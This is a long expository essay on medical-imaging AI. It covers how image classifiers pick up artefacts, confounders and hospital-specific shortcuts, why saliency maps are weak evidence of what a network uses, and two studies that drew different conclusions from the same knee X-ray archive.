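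Testing on held-back images exposes most chance patterns, but it is less reliable when researchers try many candidates. Suppose 1,000 measurements are unrelated to a disease, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test. About 50 will pass on one group of patients, and two or three of those will pass again on a second group. A pattern that has passed twice may therefore still be due to chance, and readers can't judge this without knowing how many candidates the researchers tried. A chance pattern still fits the definition of noise, because it would fail with enough new patients, but passing two tests does not show whether a pattern is noise.

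Processing artefacts are hard to recognise when the body helps to cause them. An MRI scanner builds its image from a limited number of spatial frequencies, so false lines can appear beside sharp boundaries, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. In the spine, such a line can look like syringomyelia, a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord. Although a real boundary produces the line, it counts as an artefact under the definition because the patient has no cavity. Scanning at a finer resolution would move the line closer to the boundary, whereas a real cavity would stay in place.

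A confounder can also affect the body itself. In a mining town, for example, many men might have lung disease from dust and thick finger bones from heavy work. A network could predict the lung disease from X-rays of their hands. The thick bones are real features of the patients, not artefacts of the X-ray machine, but they predict the disease only because mining causes both. Among farmers with equally thick finger bones, the prediction would fail. Showing that a feature belongs to the body therefore does not show that it is a sign of the disease in general.

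The chest tube that reveals a collapsed lung is a trace of treatment, but its category should cover every trace of care, including tests. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which staff order a laboratory test predicts whether the patient will die, in some cases better than the test result does. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that doctors have the results on their rounds, and a test at another hour often means that somebody is worried. Ordering a test does not treat the patient or change anything in the body, but the order belongs with the chest tube because a model that uses it learns what the staff already suspected.

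The diabetes network shows how difficult it can be to identify a stand-in. Adding its score to the patient's age, sex, race, body mass index and neighbourhood improved the prediction, so the score did more than stand in for those recorded facts. But body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. If the network estimates fatness better than the index does, its score will improve the prediction without revealing anything new about diabetes. A feature can therefore add information to a crude number in the patient's record and still be a stand-in for the underlying variable.

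The line between detecting a known sign more finely and discovering a new one can be unclear. Radiologists look for specks of calcium on mammograms, and a network might detect specks too faint for anyone to see. If these indicate cancer for the same reason as the visible ones, the network has only extended a familiar sign, though that could still save lives. If the faint specks came from some other process in the tissue and indicated a different risk, the network would have found a new sign, and "calcium specks" would be the wrong name for it. Telling the two cases apart would require examining the tissue, since the network would respond to the specks in either case.

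It is hard to decide whether the impression radiologists get from a half-second view of a mammogram counts as a new biomarker. That impression predicted cancer slightly better than chance, even from earlier images with no visible sign of the disease. If that result is sound, something in the tissue indicates a risk that doctors do not usually measure. Nobody has established what it is, so other laboratories cannot measure it, and the result is better described as evidence that a biomarker exists. Even a well-measured biomarker need not explain the disease, because a property can indicate an illness without helping to cause it.

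### When one researcher's artefact is another's result

Some of these definitions depend on what the investigator is trying to find out. Buckner accepts this for artefacts. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately put many lens flares into his first *Star Trek* film to suggest a bright future, so they were not artefacts in that film.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Doctors sort such patients into classes by their general health before an operation. Severely ill patients, in class 4, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A biologist who picks patients with plenty of data will therefore pick too many sick ones. A manager deciding how many nurses a ward needs, however, can use the number of tests as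 a convenient measure of how ill its patients are.

Biologists were misled in this way when they attributed 24-hour variation in critically ill patients' blood sugar to the body's internal clock. Later work, described in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, showed that at least part of the variation arose because staff sampled the sicker patients more intensively. A pattern that helps a planner could mislead a biologist using the same records, so one might conclude that "artefact" is only a name for whatever a researcher doesn't want.

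WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* describes how the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver came to study artefacts. At a synthetic biology laboratory in Princeton, Dan-Cohen watched two scientists spend months trying to convince reviewers that their main result was not an artefact. The scientists had made something new from biological parts without knowing exactly how, and part of their claim was that they did not need to know. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition of an artefact in the philosophy of science and found none, so she and Craver wrote one.

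In the causal part of their definition, an artefact arises when some other process disrupts the chain of causes by which an instrument is supposed to connect the thing under study to the data. The pragmatic part is that which chain is the right one depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Their example is ultrasound, in which kidney stones make the image sparkle. An anatomist would call the sparkle an artefact, because nothing in a kidney sparkles, but it shows a doctor looking for stones that something in the kidney is scattering sound in a distinctive way.

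This makes the distinction depend on a purpose, but the distinction remains real. The anatomist and the doctor can agree on everything about what causes the sparkle. Once they have said what they want to know, whether the sparkle is a good guide to it is a question of fact, and either could get the answer wrong. A viewer who mistook one of Abrams's flares for a phaser beam would also be wrong, whatever the director intended. Not every category changes with the purpose. A chance pattern is useless to both the biologist and the planner, because it will not predict anything for either of them.

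WashU's *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, takes a stronger position and argues against constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory only has to fit what we can observe and need not be true of what we can't. According to the abstract, the demand to avoid artefacts is a demand for contact with reality, and an empiricist cannot restate it as a demand for theories that fit the data. An empiricist might answer that artefacts are just patterns that observably vanish when researchers change the instrument. That explanation works for the grain of the old X-ray machine, but it works less well when every available instrument produces the same artefact, because the pattern would never vanish even though it isn't part of the patient.

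A model's purpose also limits what researchers may claim from it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that predicts complications from blood tests, and notes that doctors test more often when the disease is severe and the treatment complex. The researchers ran control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. If most of a model's success came from that pattern, the model might still help a hospital plan, but it would be poor evidence about how cancer changes the blood. Its predictions could also become unreliable if the hospital changed its testing schedule, even if the disease stayed the same.

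## What a highlighted region shows and what it leaves open

Researchers usually begin with a saliency map when they want to find out whether a network responds to the disease, the scanner or the hospital's testing habits. Different methods can produce different maps for the same network and image.

### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest is the input gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel $x_i$ would change the network's score $S$ for a diagnosis:

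$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains that this amounts to replacing the network with a weighted sum of pixels that behaves almost identically for images close to the one in question. For images that differ more, the two may behave very differently.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper of that name, starts from a late layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, which gives one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

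$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The second formula sets negative values to zero, so a region that counted against the diagnosis looks the same as one that made no difference. The resulting map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

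Occlusion needs no calculus. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and watched the output. The score for each region $r$ is the drop it causes:

$$O_r = S(\text{whole image}) - S(\text{image with } r \text{ covered})$$

This method produced the diabetes network's heat maps. It is slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square.

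A toy example shows how the three can give different results. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 6, 3 and 0. The network has a single filter that passes on each pixel's brightness, capped at 4, so the feature map is 4, 3, 0. The score is the sum of these values, 7.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
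| Grad-CAM | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion with black (0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion with grey (3) | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The first pixel contributes most to the score, but its gradient is zero because making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. The third contributes nothing, but brightening it would raise the score. The occlusion results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. All of these rows are correct, because each measures a different property of the same network.

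Covering one square at a time can also miss a feature that occurs in many places. Zech and colleagues found that most parts of an NIH X-ray were each enough to reveal where it came from. If a network used all of them, covering any one would barely change its output, and the occlusion map would be almost blank.

### Maps that outlast the network's training

A map may look sensible yet depend little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made a new map at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network has any useful knowledge of the task, so a map that depends on such knowledge should change a great deal.

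When the network's weights were randomised, maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly did. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one and then multiplies by the difference between the two, gave a mixed result. Randomising the last layers scrambled which pixels had positive and negative scores, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible as more layers were randomised, so someone looking at the map would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

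Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the maps produced by guided backpropagation. On an X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs and the border of the heart whatever the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the task and the images. It reports that when pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a map has few other places to mark, so the maps for the two networks may look the same. Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a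 map can change whenever the network changes and still describe the network badly.

### Comparing maps with marked lesions

A radiologist would naturally test a saliency map by checking whether it finds the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines drawn around collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each map as a guess about which pixels lay inside the marked area. Their score combines precision and recall, counted in pixels, over all possible cut-offs, and a perfect score is 1.

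| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked areas in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a single picture, the same for every patient, made without looking at the patient's X-ray. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, did significantly better than this picture. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but adds up pixel scores over whole regions. But when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights, XRAI failed their check on both sets of X-rays because its maps stayed too similar to the originals. The method that agreed best with the marked lesions was therefore among those that depended least on the network's training. For pneumonia, two other methods located the disease better with random weights than with trained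 ones.

Guided backpropagation passed this check on both sets, although it had failed on photographs. That fits the argument that the results of these checks depend on the images, though Arun and colleagues also used a different passing threshold.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lungs ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the collapse. The researchers treat the low similarity as a weakness of the maps. But the networks may partly explain it, since two that score equally well can rely on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ.

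The maps have also done poorly in other comparisons. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, and the maps did worse than clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

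All these scores are based on the assumption that a good map marks the lesion. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network might detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube, most of which may lie outside the outlined area, and that a map that correctly marked the tube would then lose points. Conversely, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or processing, regardless of what the network used.

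*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, calls a map plausible if it matches clinical expectations and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) applies this distinction to maps that concentrate more on the lesion. Its example is a standard collection of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour. On these scans, a map confined to the tumour would look better to a doctor, but the network might still be using the rest of the scan.

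*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines both kinds of test in a three-part audit. First, a map has to overlap the marked area more than it overlaps shifted or random boxes. Second, it has to match outlines drawn by radiologists. The third test divides the image into 256 patches and covers each in turn to see whether the patches with high scores affect the answer. Every medical vision-language model in the audit, the kind that learns from images and text together, failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. So some maps of some networks can be trusted about location, but that has to be shown for each combination of method and model.

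### A proof about two popular methods

Some methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, come with mathematical guarantees that seem to set them apart. SHAP estimates each feature's fair share of the output by adding and removing features in many combinations. Users often want to know whether the network's answer would change if a part of the image were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these guarantees do not help answer that question.

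The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ for the features of an image $x$ always add up to the difference between the network's output for $x$ and its average output for a set of comparison images $\mu$, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

The baseline is often a black image or the training data. A method is linear if, for any network that is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

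Two further conditions apply. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of network must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a network responds to small changes in a hospital's watermark, and decides by looking only at the watermark's score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the chance of finding none when there is none, each taken for the network on which the user's rule does worst. The theorem states that

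$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and does just as well.

A hypothetical example with a one-pixel image shows why. The baseline is black, 0, and the pixel's brightness is 100. Two networks both give a probability of disease of 0.2 at 0 and 0.9 at 100, so by completeness the pixel's score is 0.7 in both. The first network's output rises to 0.9 by brightness 50 and then stays there. The second network's output stays at 0.2 until brightness 90, then rises steadily to 0.9 at 100. Darkening the pixel by 5 doesn't change the first network's output, but lowers the second's to 0.55. The scores are identical because they measure the total change in output between black and 100, while the user is asking what happens near 100.

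The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network of a type, but individual maps may still be useful. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which reliably detects a model's response to sufficiently small changes, or linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, because their scores don't have to add up in the way the theorem requires.

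Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on three collections of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing, but so did the plain gradient and the other local methods. The tests covered individual pixels, which matter less to a doctor than whole regions, though the theorem extends to groups of features.

Their remedy is to change the feature many times and watch the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would raise no false alarms and would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes that there is a limit on how abruptly the network's output can change, and that someone already suspects the watermark.

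### Hiding the lungs

Researchers can test a region's importance without a map by removing that region from the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, for five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They trained one set of networks on whole X-rays and four sets on masked ones. Two of the masked versions hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and the other two showed only the lungs or only the rectangle.

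Sourget and colleagues found that their networks predicted chest conditions well whenever the training and test X-rays were masked in the same way. The AUC for fluid around the lungs was always at least 0.85. With the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia, whereas a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

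Shortcuts may not explain all of this. Masking the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and some of the fluid may lie outside the mask. An X-ray showing only the lungs also looks unlike anything those networks were trained on. Covering the lungs with a rectangle is the better test, because it also hides their shape and most of the chest.

A radiology resident with five years of experience read some of the same images. He found two of the 35 cases of disease in X-rays with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the networks were using something he did not recognise, which could be either a shortcut or an unknown sign of disease elsewhere in the body.

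Testing on images from another source gives some indication of whether what a network learned applies beyond the original hospital. On a large American collection, the networks trained on X-rays without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, close to guessing. This suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the original hospital, though they were also being tested on whole X-rays for the first time, which probably lowered their scores too. The scores of the networks trained on whole X-rays also fell, to between 0.56 and 0.72.

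SHAP maps explained part of the network's success. Some highlighted pacemakers, which are common in patients with enlarged hearts but do not cause the enlargement. Others highlighted the edges of the image, and Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the network to use them.

### The right place and the wrong property

The same study examined glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the width of the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre, with the width of the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

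The masking results here looked reassuring. Networks scored 0.78 when they saw only the disc, 0.68 when they saw the whole photograph, and 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, when the disc was hidden. The SHAP map marked both the disc and the borders of the photograph, which differed between the three cameras.

Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma, but not in those of healthy eyes. For networks trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested. The eyes and their cups had not changed, so the networks must have been responding to the size of the visible area or to its new border. Disc size varies between populations, and a network that treats large discs as diseased would make more mistakes in some groups than others.

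This test changed how much of the photograph was visible without altering the disc, and it used networks trained on masked pictures, so it does not prove that the network trained on whole photographs relied on disc size. A heat map could not show this either, because it would have a bright spot in the same place whether the network compared the cup with the disc or measured only the disc.

A saliency map assigns a number to each location in an image, but the number does not show whether the network used the brightness, texture, outline or size of what is there. Finding out requires changing one property while keeping the others the same, as Makino and colleagues did when they blurred the inside or the outside of regions that radiologists had marked on mammograms.

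### Judging a map by agreement or by a story

Without such experiments, people judge maps by looking at them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, counts a heat map for pneumonia as plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Harvard Medical School likewise suggests that heat maps could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas they do or on irrelevant spots.

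Checking a map against what doctors expect works when they already know everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis. If they don't, it rules out discoveries in advance. The diabetes network's maps marked places where radiologists do not look for diabetes, so they would fail this check even if the fat there were a good sign of the disease. Selvaraju and colleagues hoped that people would one day learn from the explanations of models that far outperform them, but doctors who relied on this check would reject any map that showed them something new.

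The alternative is to accept an unexpected region if an expert can explain why it might matter, but that explanation is very weak evidence if the expert could have explained any other region as well. Pyrros and colleagues had a reasonable explanation in fat stored deep in the trunk. If the maps had marked the heart instead, that would also have made sense, because diabetes damages the heart and blood vessels. The spine could have been explained by changes in bone, and the shoulders by loss of muscle. When a disease affects most of the body, an expert can explain almost any highlighted part of a chest X-ray, and the explanation would sound just as good if the network were using detector noise in the same place.

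Different explanation methods can produce conflicting maps of the same image. Grad-CAM may highlight a mass in the lung while SHAP highlights the edge of the picture. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against choosing the map that fits their intuition, because that only confirms what they already thought.

Covering or altering the region and checking whether the network's answer changes does not rely on an expert's expectations or imagination. But this test shows only whether the network uses the region. Even a map that accurately highlights the regions the network uses cannot show that what the network found there is a feature of the patient.

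### Whether maps can still catch mistakes

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that this standard is too demanding. A map that is poor proof may still suggest where to look or reveal an obvious mistake. Examples include the pacemakers and a well-known earlier case in which a map showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

Software can also search for such mistakes across many images at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts the maps of many images into clusters, each of which may represent a different rule the network follows. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into named parts and averages the saliency in each. This exposed shortcuts that ordinary testing could have missed because they had so little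 effect on accuracy.

In most of the famous cases, though, the cue was easy to recognise once marked. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They trained networks to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays and to assess knee X-rays. In some training sets they planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) that coincided with one answer. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images produced that answer more than 85% of the time.

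When the researchers knew about the tag and tested X-rays that contained it, the maps did mark it. On the hand X-rays, for networks that used the tag, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For networks that did not use the tag, it was still 0.46 to 0.61. The maps tended to highlight the tag whether or not the network used it, perhaps because its letters have sharp edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to people who knew about it.

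X-rays without the tag did not clearly show that the network relied on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple case of the same problem. Researchers added a red square to the training photographs of sheep, and the network learned to depend on it. It often classified sheep without the square as cows, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the mistake, but a map of the photograph cannot mark something that isn't in it.

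Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a planted cue, people who had no warning and saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4, while those who also saw saliency maps gave a median of 3. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was still 3 when the researchers told participants about possible cues.

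*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to measure this for all types of explanation. Even if the maps contain information about such a cue, a person looking at them may not notice it, and a hospital that doesn't suspect one has no clean network for comparison.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares maps of the image regions that networks use to predict a disease with maps of those used to predict an attribute such as the patient's sex. If the regions match, the disease network may be using the attribute, even when nobody can see the cue in the image. However, researchers have to choose the attribute first, and two networks can use different properties of the same region.

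The reply therefore holds for visible, local mistakes, especially when someone already suspects them. Maps are more useful as a source of hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the effort of testing it. The diabetes maps gave researchers a reason to measure fat in the trunk, which they can do with a CT scan. A map can't mark scanner noise or a slight blur across the whole picture, because neither has a specific location. The hypothesis that a model relies on them has to come from someone who knows how the hospital made the images.

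## Pain and beer drinking predicted from the same knee X-rays

Two research teams drew different conclusions from the same archive of knee X-rays. The archive comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that recruited 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee (a gradual breakdown of the joint) or a high risk of it, and X-rayed them over several years at five clinical sites. One team trained a network to predict patients' pain from the X-rays, and concluded that radiologists' grades miss physical causes of pain. The other trained networks to predict who avoids beer and who avoids refried beans, and concluded that claims to have found new medical information in images need much stronger evidence. Both teams used ResNet-18, a small standard convolutional network.

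### Training on patients' reports of pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (severe), by looking for features such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The grade predicts pain poorly. Some people with badly damaged joints feel very little pain, and Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Most earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson and her colleagues considered whether the knees themselves differ in ways the grade doesn't measure. The scale's developers had worked with white British patients decades earlier.

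Pierson and colleagues therefore trained their network mainly on what patients said. Each patient had answered questions about pain in activities such as straightening the knee, which gave a score from 0 to 100 for each knee, with lower scores for worse pain. The network also had to predict 19 things that radiologists had recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its loss for each knee was

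$$(y-\hat{y})^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{19}(c_j-\hat{c}_j)^2$$

where $y$ is the reported pain, $c_j$ are the radiologists' findings, the hats mark the network's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the findings count. The second term was meant to steer the network towards medically relevant features. The network saw only the X-ray, never the findings. It learned from 2,877 patients, and the researchers tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others.

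To measure how much of the racial gap the score explained, they fitted the equation

$$\text{pain} = a + b \times \text{Black} + c \times \text{severity}$$

in which "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so $b$ is the gap between patients whose knees are equally severe. Without any measure of severity, the gap was 10.6 points. It was 9.7 points with the radiologists' grade as the measure and 6.1 points with the network's score. The grade thus explained 9% of the gap and the score 43%. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, for each site in turn.

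| Gap in pain | Size in points | Explained by grade | Explained by network | Explained by network at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% | 31% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 16% | 32% | 27% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% | 20% |

More than half of the racial gap remains. A report on the study, cited by UNC School of Medicine, argues that broader psychological and social causes, such as stress from racism, also need attention. The network also did not predict any one person's pain well. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

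### Checks on the pain score

A continuous score might predict pain better than a five-step grade simply because it is finer, so Pierson and colleagues sorted the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. These groups still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain. They matched the grades for only 49% of knees, so the network had ranked the knees differently.

Pierson and colleagues also tested whether the network had only found a better way to combine signs that radiologists already know. The 19 recorded findings together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the score predicted pain just as well after they adjusted for those findings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the archive's radiologists had recorded most of the findings only for people who developed arthritis at some point, and Pierson and colleagues entered zero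 for everyone else. If the network detected a small bony spur in one of those other knees, the spur would have counted as something radiologists do not measure.

To look for confounders, the researchers adjusted for the clinical site, the visit, age, sex, body mass index, past injuries, smoking and drinking. A predicted score one point worse corresponded to reported pain 0.94 points worse before the adjustment and 0.77 points worse after it. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did at every site it had not trained on, and within each band of body mass index. Among patients who reported the same pain at the start, a worse score predicted a higher chance of severe pain later. A heat map, made by covering one part of the X-ray at a time, highlighted the joint and its surroundings.

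A network that can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray could appear to explain part of the racial gap in pain without detecting anything wrong with the knee. In response, Pierson and colleagues showed that the score predicted pain within racial groups and after adjustment for race, income and education. But a score can do that even if its effect on the gap comes from recognising race. Suppose that knees are equally damaged in both groups, that Black patients report pain 10 points worse for other reasons, and that the network estimates the damage correctly but predicts pain 4 points worse whenever it recognises a Black patient. The score would predict pain within each group because it includes the damage. It would also appear to explain 4 of the 10 points, although knee damage explains none of them.

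Another experiment limits how far this can go. Pierson and colleagues trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning from more varied knees, which is reasonable, but recognising race could also have contributed.

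### Beans, beer and the clinical site

The second team, at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, had also trained networks to predict pain, along with other symptoms, using more than 50,000 X-rays from the archive (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023). *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken one of these X-rays. Patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres, so recognising the centre could help predict the outcome.

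Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) then chose outcomes that nobody would expect a knee X-ray to show. Their networks predicted, with an AUC of 0.63, which patients avoided refried beans and, with an AUC of 0.73, which avoided beer. The researchers traced these predictions to several confounders. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and reports that a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

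As with pneumonia, the site alone can predict the outcome better than chance. If two sites had the same number of patients, and 70% avoided beer at one and 30% at the other, ranking patients by site would give an AUC of 0.70.

Hill and colleagues found that they could not simply remove these cues by processing the images, because a network kept from learning one cue learned another that it had previously ignored. While a site's marker is visible, the network can get from it nearly all the information about beer drinking that the site provides, so adjusting the weights to respond to the contrast produced by the local X-ray machine would hardly lower the loss. Once the marker is gone, contrast becomes useful and training strengthens those weights. If the researchers then equalise the contrast, the network may use the patient's sex, which helps if men and women in the archive drink differently.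 It would estimate sex from the bones, so no filter could remove that cue without altering the knee.

The predictions are less absurd than they sound, because drinking habits vary with sex, age and place, and an X-ray contains traces of all three. They are not evidence that beer or beans leave a mark on the knee.

The predictions also came with saliency maps, such as the refried beans maps that illustrate Dartmouth Health's account. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls the maps spurious, though they may have been faithful if they marked the cues that the networks used. The map for pain looked sensible, but it was a single representative example. Like the map of the optic disc in glaucoma, it also could not show which property of the marked region the network used.

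### What adjustment for site can separate

The pain network did not predict much better than the beer network. If half the patients avoided beer and the scores followed bell curves, the beer network's AUC of 0.73 would mean it accounted for about 16% of the variation, the same as the pain network did for pain. So predictive strength can't be the reason to treat the pain result as a likely discovery.

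Pierson and colleagues had already tested their result against several of the confounders that Hill and colleagues later exposed. The most convincing test used a site left out of training, because the network could not have learned how much pain patients there typically reported. Losing that information probably explains why the share of the racial pain gap that the network accounted for fell from 43% to 31%, although training on fewer patients could also have lowered it. If the network that predicted beer drinking relied mainly on site markers, its AUC should fall towards 0.5 in the same test.

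If the beer-drinking network relied on the patient's sex, though, it might do just as well at the new site, because sex would still be visible there and might still be associated with drinking. The pain network could likewise depend on some unrecorded fact about patients that is visible in X-rays from every site. For instance, pain may change how people stand in front of the machine, and the resulting angle of the knee would be an effect of the pain rather than a cause.

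Pierson and colleagues did not adjust for the make of the X-ray machine, and the visit number only roughly indicates the year. Testing on a new site partly addresses this, since recognizing a machine used at only one site could not have helped the model there. A more direct check would compare patients X-rayed at the same site, on the same machine and in the same year, to see whether the score still predicted which of them had more pain.

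### Evidence from outside the archive

All five sites followed the same procedures, so even a new site within the archive is a fairly easy test. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that forecast how knee arthritis would develop, which is a different task from Pierson and colleagues'. All but one of the studies trained their models on this archive, and only nine tested them on independent data. The median AUC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. Gillani and colleagues do not count a held-out site of the archive as independent, and they warn that repeated use of the same images may favour models that exploit artefacts in those images.

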